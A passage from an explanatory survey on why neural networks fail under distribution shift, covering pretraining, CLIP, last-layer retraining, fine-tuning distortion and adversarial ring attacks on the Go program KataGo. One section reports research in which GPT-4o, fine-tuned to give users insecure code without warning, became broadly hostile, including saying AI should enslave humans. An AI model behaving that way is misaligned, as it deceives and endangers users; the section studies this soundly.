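Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version of this for logistic regression, a linear classification method. The final weights are the sum of a part that the training data determine and the component of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Pretraining can therefore change predictions only on kinds of input that P never produces.

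Large networks are not linear, but in experiments they behaved much as the theorem suggests. When the test photographs were upside down or had colour tints that never occurred in training, pretrained networks did clearly better than networks trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on P. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when a tint predicted the label in training but not in the test, or when only the class frequencies changed. In these last two cases P already contains every kind of test image, and the networks fail because they learn a pattern in P that does not hold in the test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the fine-tuning data.

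### Why image-text models cope better with new styles

The best-known evidence that pretraining helps comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. It classifies a picture by finding the description that matches it best. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of ImageNet, while CLIP models lose about 6.

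Fang and colleagues tested whether captions were responsible for CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained networks on those images with either the captions or the ordinary labels. Both kinds of network followed roughly the same line relating accuracy on P to accuracy under shift. The main cause of CLIP's robustness was its more diverse set of training images.

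Diverse training images could help by teaching a network more general features, or simply by including the styles that appear in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that models lost little accuracy when trained without images that closely resembled the test images, which supports the first explanation.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that the reduced training set in that test still contained about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. They trained new CLIP models on 57 million images that were almost all natural photographs, and compared them with models trained on the same set with 13 million of the photographs replaced by renditions. Accuracy on renditions was 17.8% without them in training and 40.8% with them, while accuracy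 on photographs hardly differed (39.7% and 39.0%). Much of CLIP's success on this apparent distribution shift therefore comes from having renditions in its training data.

The first explanation is partly right. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles each model was trained on. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding other styles such as clip art and paintings, and 44.3% when training also included sketches of the tested classes. The other styles closed about 43% of the gap for sketches, but they did not help with very simple line drawings.

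Partial coverage could even reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to a class it had seen in sketch form. They then used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, which made this shortcut useless, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

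A broader pretraining set may also make no difference to a particular task. In preliminary experiments, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models to recognise animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. At the same accuracy on familiar cameras, the CLIP models did no better on new cameras than models pretrained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's pretraining set.

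### Good features that the last layer ignores

A network may fail on Q because it never learned the right feature, or because it learned the feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these cases by freezing every layer of a trained network except the last, which they retrained on a small dataset in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. The last layer only computes weighted sums of existing features, so any large improvement must come from features that the network already had.

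The table compares networks after ordinary fine-tuning with the same networks after this retraining. The worst group is the combination of label and cue with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it measures accuracy on P.

| Dataset and misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
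|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments toxicity: groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The retrained networks do worse on P, by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by 4 to 5 points on the other three datasets. Only the MultiNLI result demonstrates a selection failure at a tolerance of one point, but all four do at five points. These figures don't prove a structural conflict, because some other last layer might do well on the worst group with a smaller drop on P.

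On Waterbirds, the useful features may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when background and bird conflicted, but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network fine-tuned only on birds against grey. Both networks started with features from ImageNet, and the first could have kept these without learning anything about birds from Waterbirds.

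Networks trained from scratch also learned features that they did not use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias with pictures of a digit above a vehicle, and Kirichenko and colleagues used similar pictures. When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on pictures whose halves conflicted. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If the lower half showed a vehicle, retraining recovered high accuracy only when the upper digit didn't match the label in some of the training pictures, though 1% of them was enough.

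Retraining the last layer has limits. It raised an ImageNet network's preference for shape over texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on images with altered textures gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that the retrained networks could still rely on misleading cues.

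Someone must also know which cue to balance. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study methods that minimize the highest error among a list of known groups. They prove that there is always some group that, if left off the list, causes one of two problems. Either ordinary training does as well as the special method on the remaining groups, or the special method can return a model that does worse on the omitted group. Their own method corrects the last layer's outputs along the directions in which the network's errors concentrate. Without any information about groups, it had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It improved on ordinary training by 6.1 points on one set of hospital records, but by only 0.9 on another.

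Pretraining and last-layer retraining appear to correct different faults. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried both on satellite images from later years, and the two methods corrected mostly different mistakes. They also fine-tuned a CLIP model to recognise blond hair using just 64 pictures, half of them copies of the others with the hair colour changed. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. All 64 pictures showed women, so pretraining must have helped the model recognise blond hair on men.

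### Resolving an ambiguous task from a few examples

Better features can help a model find the examples that would settle an ambiguous task, even if the model can't settle it alone. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) let networks choose which pictures a person should label next. Each round, the pictures chosen were those on which the network was least confident.

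On Waterbirds, many of the pictures the pretrained network chose for labeling showed birds on the wrong background, and these are the pictures that distinguish the two rules. A person still had to label them, but the network needed only a fifth as many labels as it did with randomly chosen pictures to reach the same accuracy. The saving was smaller on three other datasets, where random choice needed between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many labels. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own pictures, and sometimes did worse. Pretraining probably helped partly because its features made it much easier for a linear classifier to separate the combinations of bird and background.

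The same problem arises when a language model is prompted with a few worked examples. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences with two features, either of which could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. If the prompt labels this sentence X and one about a researcher in a museum Y, the rule could concern either the subject or the location. Further examples that vary the two features separately make clear which one determines the label.

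Size alone did not make models good at this. OpenAI's largest model at the time, with 175 billion parameters, did poorly with ordinary pretraining alone. The versions also trained with human feedback did better than the human participants when given up to twenty examples, though worse than an ideal reasoner. Smaller models did not benefit from feedback in the same way.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues then fine-tuned the ordinary large model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four tasks and tested it on two new ones. It matched the best feedback-trained model. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without ambiguity made no difference. Pretraining alone seems not to have given the model the practice it needed at using later examples to rule out one of two readings. These models are long out of date, and the tasks were deliberately simple. Recent tests of ambiguity, such as *LHAW*, focus more on whether an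 agent asks its user for missing information.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Even if a network learns the right solution during pretraining, it can lose it during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. It proves for a linear model that when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on P but worse on Q.

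A network with three parameters is enough to show why. Its output is v times a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the right feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing changes only v, which reaches 1, and the network is then correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every example. If v starts at 0 and the steps are small, v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The network fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but underestimates the effect of x₂ by 21%. If v starts at 3, it ends at about 2.85, so the network overestimates the effect of x₂, making it nearly three times too large. The error on new inputs depends on the starting value of the last layer, which is usually random. This may be one reason copies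 of BERT that start from the same pretrained parameters still differ under shift.

Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In the example, v is already 1 when the second stage begins, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than linear probing on P and 7 points less accurate on Q. The two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning on both.

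A larger pretraining dataset does not necessarily prevent such losses. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one variant of ImageNet and tested them on others. Before fine-tuning, a CLIP model pretrained on two billion images was the most accurate on most of the variants. It scored 55.4% on sketches, compared with 43.2% for a model pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K. After full fine-tuning on small datasets, the CLIP model did worse than models pretrained on less data. For this model, training only the last layer worked best.

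Hwang and colleagues did not see this collapse in models pretrained with ordinary labels. For one such model, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other variants by 1.3 points, and averaging the parameters of the original model and three fine-tuned versions raised it by 3.9 points.

Researchers still treat distortion as a problem. *FACT* (2026) gives the same explanation, that fine-tuning changes features along the directions present in the new data and leaves the others as they were. Freezing the inner layers prevents this selection failure, but it creates misspecification when a task needs new features, because the network can't learn them. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a compromise in which the inner layers learn more slowly than the last one.

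### Emergent misalignment: when the general solution is the unwanted one

In the examples so far, people wanted a model to extend what it learned as broadly as possible. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues described a case where this was unwanted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't warn them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

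At least two solutions fit the fine-tuning data. The narrow one is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and the general one is to behave badly everywhere. They differ only on requests absent from the data. A control experiment suggests that the model's prior associations influenced which one it learned. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, training on the same kind of code did not produce broad misalignment.

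Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained both solutions in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, also from 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model broadly misaligned. To get the narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so the hypothesis class contains the narrow solution.

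The general solution was more efficient, achieving lower training loss than the narrow one for parameter changes of equal size. It was also more stable, since random disturbances to the parameter changes raised its loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards the general solution.

Whether this is a selection failure depends on how one defines the near-optimal set. Without a penalty on the size of the parameter change, the narrow solution belongs to the set if a larger change lets it fit P about as well as the general solution. Training then produces the general solution because it is easier to reach. With the penalty, the narrow solution may fall outside the set. Leaving the penalty out seems to give the better description, as it does for the complexity penalties that Hsu and colleagues include, because nobody wants a small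 parameter change for its own sake.

Ordinary variations in training don't seem to lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in the hope of reaching other minima, but found no strong run that was better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards, even when the model had only been pretrained. So pretraining appears to influence where the bad behaviour spreads. Earlier associations probably also determined which cues triggered needless searches in the experiments on spurious tool use.

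It is still uncertain how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced broad misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent fix depended on differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A fix that works on one dataset may therefore depend on a superficial feature of that dataset.

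### What narrows the near-optimal set

Pretraining followed by full fine-tuning only changes which member of the near-optimal set is easiest to reach. It does not narrow the set, because the set depends on risk on P, and the starting parameters do not affect the risk of any hypothesis. A network that starts from random parameters tends to find a simple function, while one that starts from pretrained parameters tends to find a function that requires little change to what it already computes.

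Developers can narrow the set of possible solutions by using what the network learned in pretraining to constrain fine-tuning. They can mix in examples from the pretraining data, or penalize changes in the network's behavior on other inputs, as Turner and colleagues did. Freezing the pretrained layers also removes candidates, but it may remove the good ones. If developers use a model such as CLIP without fine-tuning, the pretraining data are P, and every image style in them helps to exclude bad solutions.

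Even then, the pretraining data must include examples that separate the cue from the true feature. Without them, two billion images are no help. Such examples may be few and easy to collect, like the 64 pictures of women with and without blond hair.

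## When do deep-learning agents face environments they cannot represent?

Every agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot represent all of it exactly. In this strict sense, misspecification is normal for agents that act in the world. Showing that misspecification causes their failures is harder, because an inexact model may be good enough to act on, and networks often fail at things they could have represented.

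### What universal approximation leaves out

People who think neural networks are not misspecified usually cite universal approximation theorems. In the best-known version, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

The parabola y = x² shows why the region has to be bounded. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged (ReLU units), so their graphs are made of straight pieces. Fifty pieces of equal width, joining points on the parabola between x = 0 and x = 1, stay within 0.0001 of it. If the network has no bends beyond x = 1, it continues along its last piece and predicts 4.96 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. More units could add bends further out, but a finite network has finitely many bends, and beyond the last one its graph is straight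 and its error grows without limit.

The theorem also puts no limit on the number of units. Suppose a network must be able to learn any yes-or-no rule about strings of d zeros and ones. There are 2^(2^d) such rules, and a network with W parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16W) settings. The network therefore needs at least 69 billion parameters for strings of 40 symbols and at least 70 trillion for strings of 50. Real tasks have far more structure than an arbitrary list of answers, so this calculation doesn't predict how large a network any particular task needs.

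The theorem concerns functions from inputs to outputs, so it doesn't help when the right action depends on hidden state that the inputs don't reveal, such as an opponent's cards. If no function of the available information could do better than the agent's policy, the loss doesn't count towards the misspecification gap. But if earlier observations contained the missing information and the agent has no room to store them, the best policy is outside the class it can represent.

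Finally, the theorem is about one fixed function, and the world may change. Suppose the company that can quote only a single delivery time receives alternating runs of 100 city orders, which take exactly four days, and 100 rural orders, which take exactly six. The best fixed quote is five days, with an average squared error of 1. If the company instead moves its quote halfway towards the latest delivery time after each order, its errors at the start of a run are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the average squared error is about 0.05. Continual learning here makes up for a class that is too small, since a company that could quote by address would make no errors and would not need to keep adjusting.

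### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton (2024) gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may be unable to learn the best fixed solution and should keep updating an approximate one. Researchers usually model this by restricting the agent, for instance by capping how much data it can store. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such caps are arbitrary and hide the benefits of larger agents. They instead derive the restriction from the agent's place inside its environment.

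Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as an infinite set of cells, each holding one of a finite number of symbols. Every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood, and the system can simulate any computer program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on the cells around it. In their model, an embedded agent is a finite patch of cells with inputs, outputs and an internal state. They prove that when the inputs form the patch's whole boundary, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable environment.

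A finite patch has finitely many internal states, so it cannot produce some sequences of behaviour. A patch of ten two-coloured cells has 1,024 states, so with a constant input it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. Enlarging the patch raises this limit but does not remove it.

To connect the limit to learning, Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent's interactivity as the length of the shortest program that produces its future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent that will output 10,000 zeros has almost no interactivity, because both programs are short. The same is true of an agent that will output 10,000 fresh coin flips, because both programs are long and about equal in length. But an agent that is about to repeat 10,000 earlier coin flips has an interactivity of about 10,000 bits. Their first theorem shows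 that the highest achievable interactivity lies between a fraction of the agent's capacity and its full capacity, up to constants.

These proofs assume that the agent generates its behaviour from its internal state alone. An agent that can also make marks on its surroundings and read them later can do more. For example, a Turing machine, the standard model of a universal computer, is a finite automaton that reads and writes on an unlimited tape. The limit therefore applies to what an agent can hold internally, and external memory can relax it.

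The second theorem is that an agent maximizing a practical version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This version compares the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with those of a copy that keeps learning. If learning stops, the copies are identical, so the score is zero by definition. The theorem thus gives a task that requires continual learning, but it doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, has to keep learning.

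In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to choose actions that its predictor could not yet predict but could learn to. A deep network with ReLU units soon failed and produced actions with no predictable structure. A deep network without them, which can compute only linear functions before its output is rescaled, kept producing actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to this second network greatly increased the interactivity it sustained, while widening it helped only a little. A wide enough ReLU network can compute every linear function, so the ReLU network probably failed because of how it trained, not because of what it could represent. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the failure to loss of plasticity, in which networks become less able to learn as training continues.

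### Value functions that are slightly wrong

A small misspecification can also make learning impractically slow. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action in each situation. Du, Kakade and colleagues assume that this function is nearly a weighted sum of d known features (*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, 2019). They prove that if the best weighted sum has an error of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in an attempt, the number of attempts needed to find a good policy can grow exponentially with H. This holds even if nothing in the environment is random and the agent knows everything about it except the reward.

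A tree of choices shows how this can happen. Twenty choices between left and right lead to 1,048,576 final positions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Each position has 5,000 features, which together form a random vector of length 1. With so many dimensions, the overlap between two positions will hardly ever exceed about 0.1 (identical positions would have an overlap of 1). If the weights equal the winning position's features, the weighted sum is 1 there and within about 0.1 of zero at all the others. So a good approximation exists, but the agent can't find the weights without finding the reward. A zero at one position is almost no evidence about the rest, and searching them one by one takes about 524,000 attempts on average.

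If the values had been exactly a weighted sum of the features, the agent could have worked out all the weights from 5,000 well-chosen attempts. The misspecification reduces accuracy only slightly here, but it prevents the agent from generalizing from the positions it has tried.

Replies by Van Roy and Dong and by Lattimore and Szepesvári clarified when the explosion occurs. When the problem is only to choose one action from many, a learner that tries a modest number of actions can always find one whose reward is within about δ√d of the best, where δ is the approximation error. In the tree, δ√d is 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the error were 0.001, the bound would be about 0.07, ignoring constants. According to Du and colleagues, the replies also show that the lower bound Du and colleagues proved depends on δ and d in the right way.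 Lattimore and Szepesvári extend the guarantee to reinforcement learning when the features nearly fit the value function of every policy and the agent can restart from any situation.

A richer function class does not remove the difficulty, because the lower bounds also hold for any class that contains the linear functions, including neural networks. The difficulty can also arise without misspecification. Du and colleagues prove another exponential lower bound for a case in which a linear rule represents the optimal policy perfectly, with a margin. Information about where to look does help. In the tree, one demonstration that ends at the winning position is enough, and the paper proves an exponential gap between reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Some algorithms also succeed with imperfect features if training starts from situations that a good policy would visit. This condition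 resembles the bounded density ratio that limited misspecification amplification under covariate shift.

### Superhuman Go programs and rings of stones

In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that learned mainly by playing against itself. Each step of the search is called a "visit", and KataGo plays better than the best humans with far fewer than 4,096 visits per move.

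Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. They could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent loses to human amateurs.

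A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs, which share the weakness.

To counter the attack, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original opponent, but Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further and it began to win again, still using rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer for image-like inputs. The table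 shows how often attackers won with rings.

| Defending network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
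| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. Training the new attacker in the table took less than 5% as much computation as training the network it beat, but the attacker rarely won when that network used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

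*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and the other with some transformer blocks. Each network played the original attacker 720 times, from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But nobody had retrained the attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that retraining can make a large difference.

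### Could the network have judged the rings correctly?

KataGo's developer suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe. For instance, it could pass counts of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This works for groups that branch, but around a ring the network could count the same points repeatedly. Large rings rarely matter in ordinary games, so a network with this fault performs almost as well on P, its games against itself, as one without it, and the faulty method therefore belongs to the near-optimal set.

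Several findings suggest that the network could have learned better. In the nine-round experiment, each defender started from the previous one's parameters, kept the same architecture, and learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. So parameters exist that handle those rings, at least with a little search. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The network's internal activity was similar through the 25th layer but differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on rings changed these channels much as breaking the ring did, so the original network may already have distinguished the two cases without using the difference correctly.

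Depth alone does not seem to prevent a correct judgement. A small convolutional filter passes information one point further with each layer, so information needs 36 layers to travel halfway around a ring along the edge of the board. The 2022 network had 40 blocks, or about 80 layers if each block has two, as in the standard design. But the network also uses those layers for everything else it computes, and a winding ring can be longer.

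However, every defended network that Tseng and colleagues tested still lost to a new kind of ring, although people find the variants about equally easy to handle. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play another likely cause, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem.

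KataGo learned to defend against some kinds of rings, so its original mistake on those was a selection failure. It is still unknown whether a network of KataGo's size could judge every ring correctly. A large enough network could, because the board has finitely many positions, but a network that stored the answer for every position would be far too large to build.

### Limits that computation, memory and tools can remove

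Extra computation can often remove the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers. Chain of thought does this for transformers, and search does something similar for Go programs. But even at 10 million visits, when a single move took over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the original attacker.

External memory helps in the same way when the agent can write down what it has no room to store. Tools can supply facts that its inputs lack, as web search did in the experiments on spurious tool use, but they can't supply information that nobody has recorded. And in an unstructured search like the tree, a larger network would still need about as many attempts as a smaller one.

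However large an agent is, two limits remain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that includes itself, because its model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent. The second limit applies to agents that stop learning. The Go attackers trained against networks with fixed parameters, so they could keep searching for a weakness while the defender stayed the same. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update during use, which is the kind of continual learning that the big world hypothesis supports. KataGo's developers tried a slower version, retraining between attacks, but it had not removed the weakness by May 2024.

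## How can one tell which kind of failure has occurred?

Researchers can use six tests to find out why a network fails on Q. Success in any of them usually proves that a good hypothesis exists, but failure is much weaker evidence that none does, because researchers may not have found it.

An invented example with made-up numbers shows how the tests work. A network labels photographs from automatic wildlife cameras as deer or boar. It learned from 20,000 daytime photographs (P) and labels 95% of held-out ones correctly. At night (Q) the cameras switch to infrared and take grey pictures, and its accuracy falls to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People label 92% of the night photographs correctly, so the pictures contain enough information. The network may be unable to recognise animals in grey pictures, or it may rely on coat colour when body shape would work about as well.

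### Training on both distributions

Suppose the researchers retrain the same architecture on the daytime photographs plus 20,000 labelled night ones, and the new model reaches 94% accuracy by day and 90% at night. The hypothesis class then contains a function that works in both settings, so misspecification can explain little of the original drop in accuracy.

If the retrained network reached only 65% at night, the cause would be unclear. If it could not fit the night photographs it was trained on, it may lack capacity, or training may have failed to find a good solution. If it fit those photographs but failed on new ones taken at night, it may only need more examples.

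Success doesn't show that the network has learned the right rule. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic problems, which list some facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows. They generated the problems in two ways. One method chooses the facts and rules, then works out which statements are true. The other chooses which statements are true, then finds facts and rules to match. Either method can produce every problem of this type.

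On problems that take six steps of reasoning, BERT trained with the first method scored 95.5% on new problems from that method but 57.3% on problems from the second. After training on both, it scored 95.6% on a mixture of the two, but 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the second method. BERT had learned statistical regularities instead of logic. For example, a statement is more likely to follow when a problem contains more rules. The wildlife network could likewise have learned to use colour in colour pictures and shape in grey ones, and it might then fail on a deer covered in snow.

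### Writing the solution into the weights

Zhang and colleagues could rule out a lack of capacity because they had also set BERT's parameters by hand. The first layer reads the text, and each later layer carries out one step of reasoning. This network solved every problem that needed at most ten steps. Such a construction is the strongest evidence that a model class contains a solution, but it doesn't show that training can find it. Failing to build one doesn't show that the class lacks a solution. That requires an impossibility proof, such as the one for parity in one-layer transformers.

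In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a small recurrent network that recognises strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. It was correct up to 1,500 a's, the longest strings they tested. Among trained networks of the same type, the best first failed at 73 a's. Its training strings had at most 21 a's and its validation strings at most 71.

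A hand-built solution is also a useful starting point for training. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started gradient descent from perfect networks for three such languages. Training with the usual penalties on large weights, or with no penalty, moved the networks away from the perfect solution and made them worse on test data, because they overfitted the finite sample. This is estimation error rather than structural conflict, because no function has a lower risk on P than the correct network. Training with a penalty on the network's description length and a different search method mostly preserved the correct solutions or found simpler ones.

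Nobody can write a boar detector by hand, but researchers can set some of its weights. If every filter in the first layer gives equal weight to red, green and blue, the network cannot use colour. Suppose researchers fix those weights, train the rest of the network on daytime photographs alone, and get 94% accuracy by day and 86% at night. The model class then contains a solution that does not use colour, and training can reach it without night photographs. If they now let the first layer change and night accuracy falls back to 65%, training pushes the network towards using colour even when it starts from a good solution.

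### Retraining with other seeds

Suppose ten copies of the original network, trained with different seeds, score between 94.8% and 95.2% by day and between 57% and 63% at night. The 6-point spread at night may be noise. On a test set of 500 night photographs, the scores of ten equally good copies with independent mistakes would typically span about 7 points.

A single copy with 86% accuracy at night would have proved a selection failure. Finding no such copy is weak evidence against a selection failure, because training may favour colour whatever the seed.

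### Adding examples that separate the candidates

Next, the researchers add labelled night photographs to the original training set a few at a time. Suppose 50 raise night accuracy to 72% and 200 raise it to 85%, while daytime accuracy stays at about 95%. Suppose also that adding 200 more daytime photographs instead changes nothing. The class is therefore adequate, and a 1% share of night photographs is enough to overcome most of the network's tendency to rely on colour. If it had taken 10,000 night photographs, the class could still be adequate, but that tendency would be stronger or the useful features harder to learn.

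In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) applied this test to two older language models that judge whether one sentence implies another. Adding the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" misled both models. For one of them, fine-tuning on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap in accuracy, and performance on ordinary sentences stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data lacked variety. Fine-tuning on misspelled sentences helped neither model much, which they attribute to a weakness in the models. This second conclusion is less certain, because more examples or a different training schedule might have worked.

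The test can also give a false success. On sentences involving numbers, 100 examples closed the gap for one model, but its accuracy on ordinary sentences dropped substantially. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on these sentences. Similarly, if nearly all the added night photographs showed boar, the wildlife network could learn that grey pictures mean boar.

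### Training models to disagree

Researchers can also search the near-optimal set directly by training several models that agree on P and differ on Q. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head learns to label the training data correctly, while a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data from Q towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two heads could use the same feature and give opposite answers. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that does best on them.

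Suppose one head of the wildlife network is 60% accurate at night and the other is 84% accurate, while both are about 95% accurate by day. If their mistakes at night are independent, they disagree on 43% of the night photographs, and the second head is right on 78% of these disagreements. Labelling 16 randomly chosen disagreements would identify the better head about 99% of the time. The better head's success at night would show that the other head's failure is a selection failure, since both fit P equally well.

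Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. DivDis had 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. With four labelled images from Q, it also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

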